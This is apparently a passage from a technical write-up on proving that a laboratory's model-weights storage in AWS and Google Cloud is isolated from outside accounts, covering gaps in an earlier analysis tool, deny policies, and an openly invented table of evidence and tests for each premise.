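The tool leaves out conditions and resource policies. Jeon and colleagues don't explain how it handles a deny that has a condition. If it ignores the condition, it could miss access that the deny doesn't always block. The missing resource policies are a larger gap. A bucket policy could grant access directly to a Stedi account, and a trust policy could let an employee assume one of the customer's own roles, which the tool would not flag as suspicious. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that resources can be shared with outside identities, and they planned to add resource policies. Their conclusion that customers "can be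 assured" nobody else can access their data therefore goes further than their analysis supports, at least in the 2023 version.

### Denies in Google Cloud

In Google Cloud, a deny policy on the weights project can enforce isolation by the same argument as D. But Policy Analyzer ignores deny policies and principal access boundaries, so it cannot confirm this. Someone has to prove, by hand or with a separate solver, that the policy denies every outsider every permission that allows reading the weights.

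To get a clean result from Policy Analyzer, the laboratory has to remove the outside grants themselves. It can avoid granting storage roles on the organization or on any folder above the weights project, and grant `reader` its role on the bucket alone. The deny policy doesn't shorten Policy Analyzer's list, but it is still worth keeping as protection against later mistakes.

### A record for the weights account

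The laboratory's evidence comes from several tools and from different times, so the laboratory needs a written record of which evidence supports which premise. The table below is an invented example of such a record, made at noon on one day, for a weights account that uses all the AWS policies described above. The last column gives a test that could show that the premise is false.

| Premise | Evidence | Age | Test |
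|---|---|---|---|
| The bucket policy refuses outside reads | Solver result for a fresh copy of the policy | 10 minutes | Try to read from the training, corporate and outside accounts, and anonymously |
| The RCP refuses them too | Copy of the RCP and of the list of accounts it applies to | 10 minutes | In a test account with an equivalent RCP, try to read an open bucket from the corporate account |
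| No outsider can assume a role in the account | Trust policies and account-level external findings | 3 hours | Try to assume `reader` and `deployer` from the corporate account |
| No outsider can decrypt with the key | Key policy, grants and external findings | 3 hours | Try to decrypt from the corporate account |
| No AWS service reads for an outsider | Neither deny on reads exempts services | 10 minutes | From an outside account, configure a service to fetch a harmless file |
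| The tools have seen every policy | List of buckets and Regions, with no error findings | 1 day | Block the tools from a harmless bucket and look for an error |
| Only the serving machines use `reader` | Network restriction and access logs | 1 hour | Search the logs for reads by `reader` from other machines |
| The inventory includes every copy | Search of storage for known files | 6 days | Hide a decoy file in the training account and see whether the search finds it |

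The test roles need broad permissions in their own accounts, because otherwise their requests could be refused even if the weights account allows them. `reader` should also fetch the same file successfully at about the same time, since a mistyped file name could cause a refusal.

If AWS allows a request that the solver's result rules out, either the formula is wrong or the copy of the policy was not the one in force. The laboratory should then distrust the solver's other results until it finds the cause. A single successful read by an outsider in the access log also refutes the claim that no outside account can read the weights. If the log contains no such read, an outsider may still have permission that nobody has used.

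The differing ages are a problem because all the premises have to be true at the same moment. Suppose an engineer checks the trust policies at nine and the bucket policy just before noon. If somebody let the corporate account assume `reader` at ten, both checks would pass even though `engineer` could read the weights at noon. The record also needs a log of policy changes between the earliest check and the latest. If a relevant policy changed in that time, the engineer repeats the checks that depend on it.

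The RCP makes reviewing some changes less urgent. If someone loosens the bucket policy, outside accounts still cannot read the files directly, because the RCP denies their requests. A change to the RCP itself should trigger an immediate review, since it is the one policy in the record that nobody in the weights account can restore.
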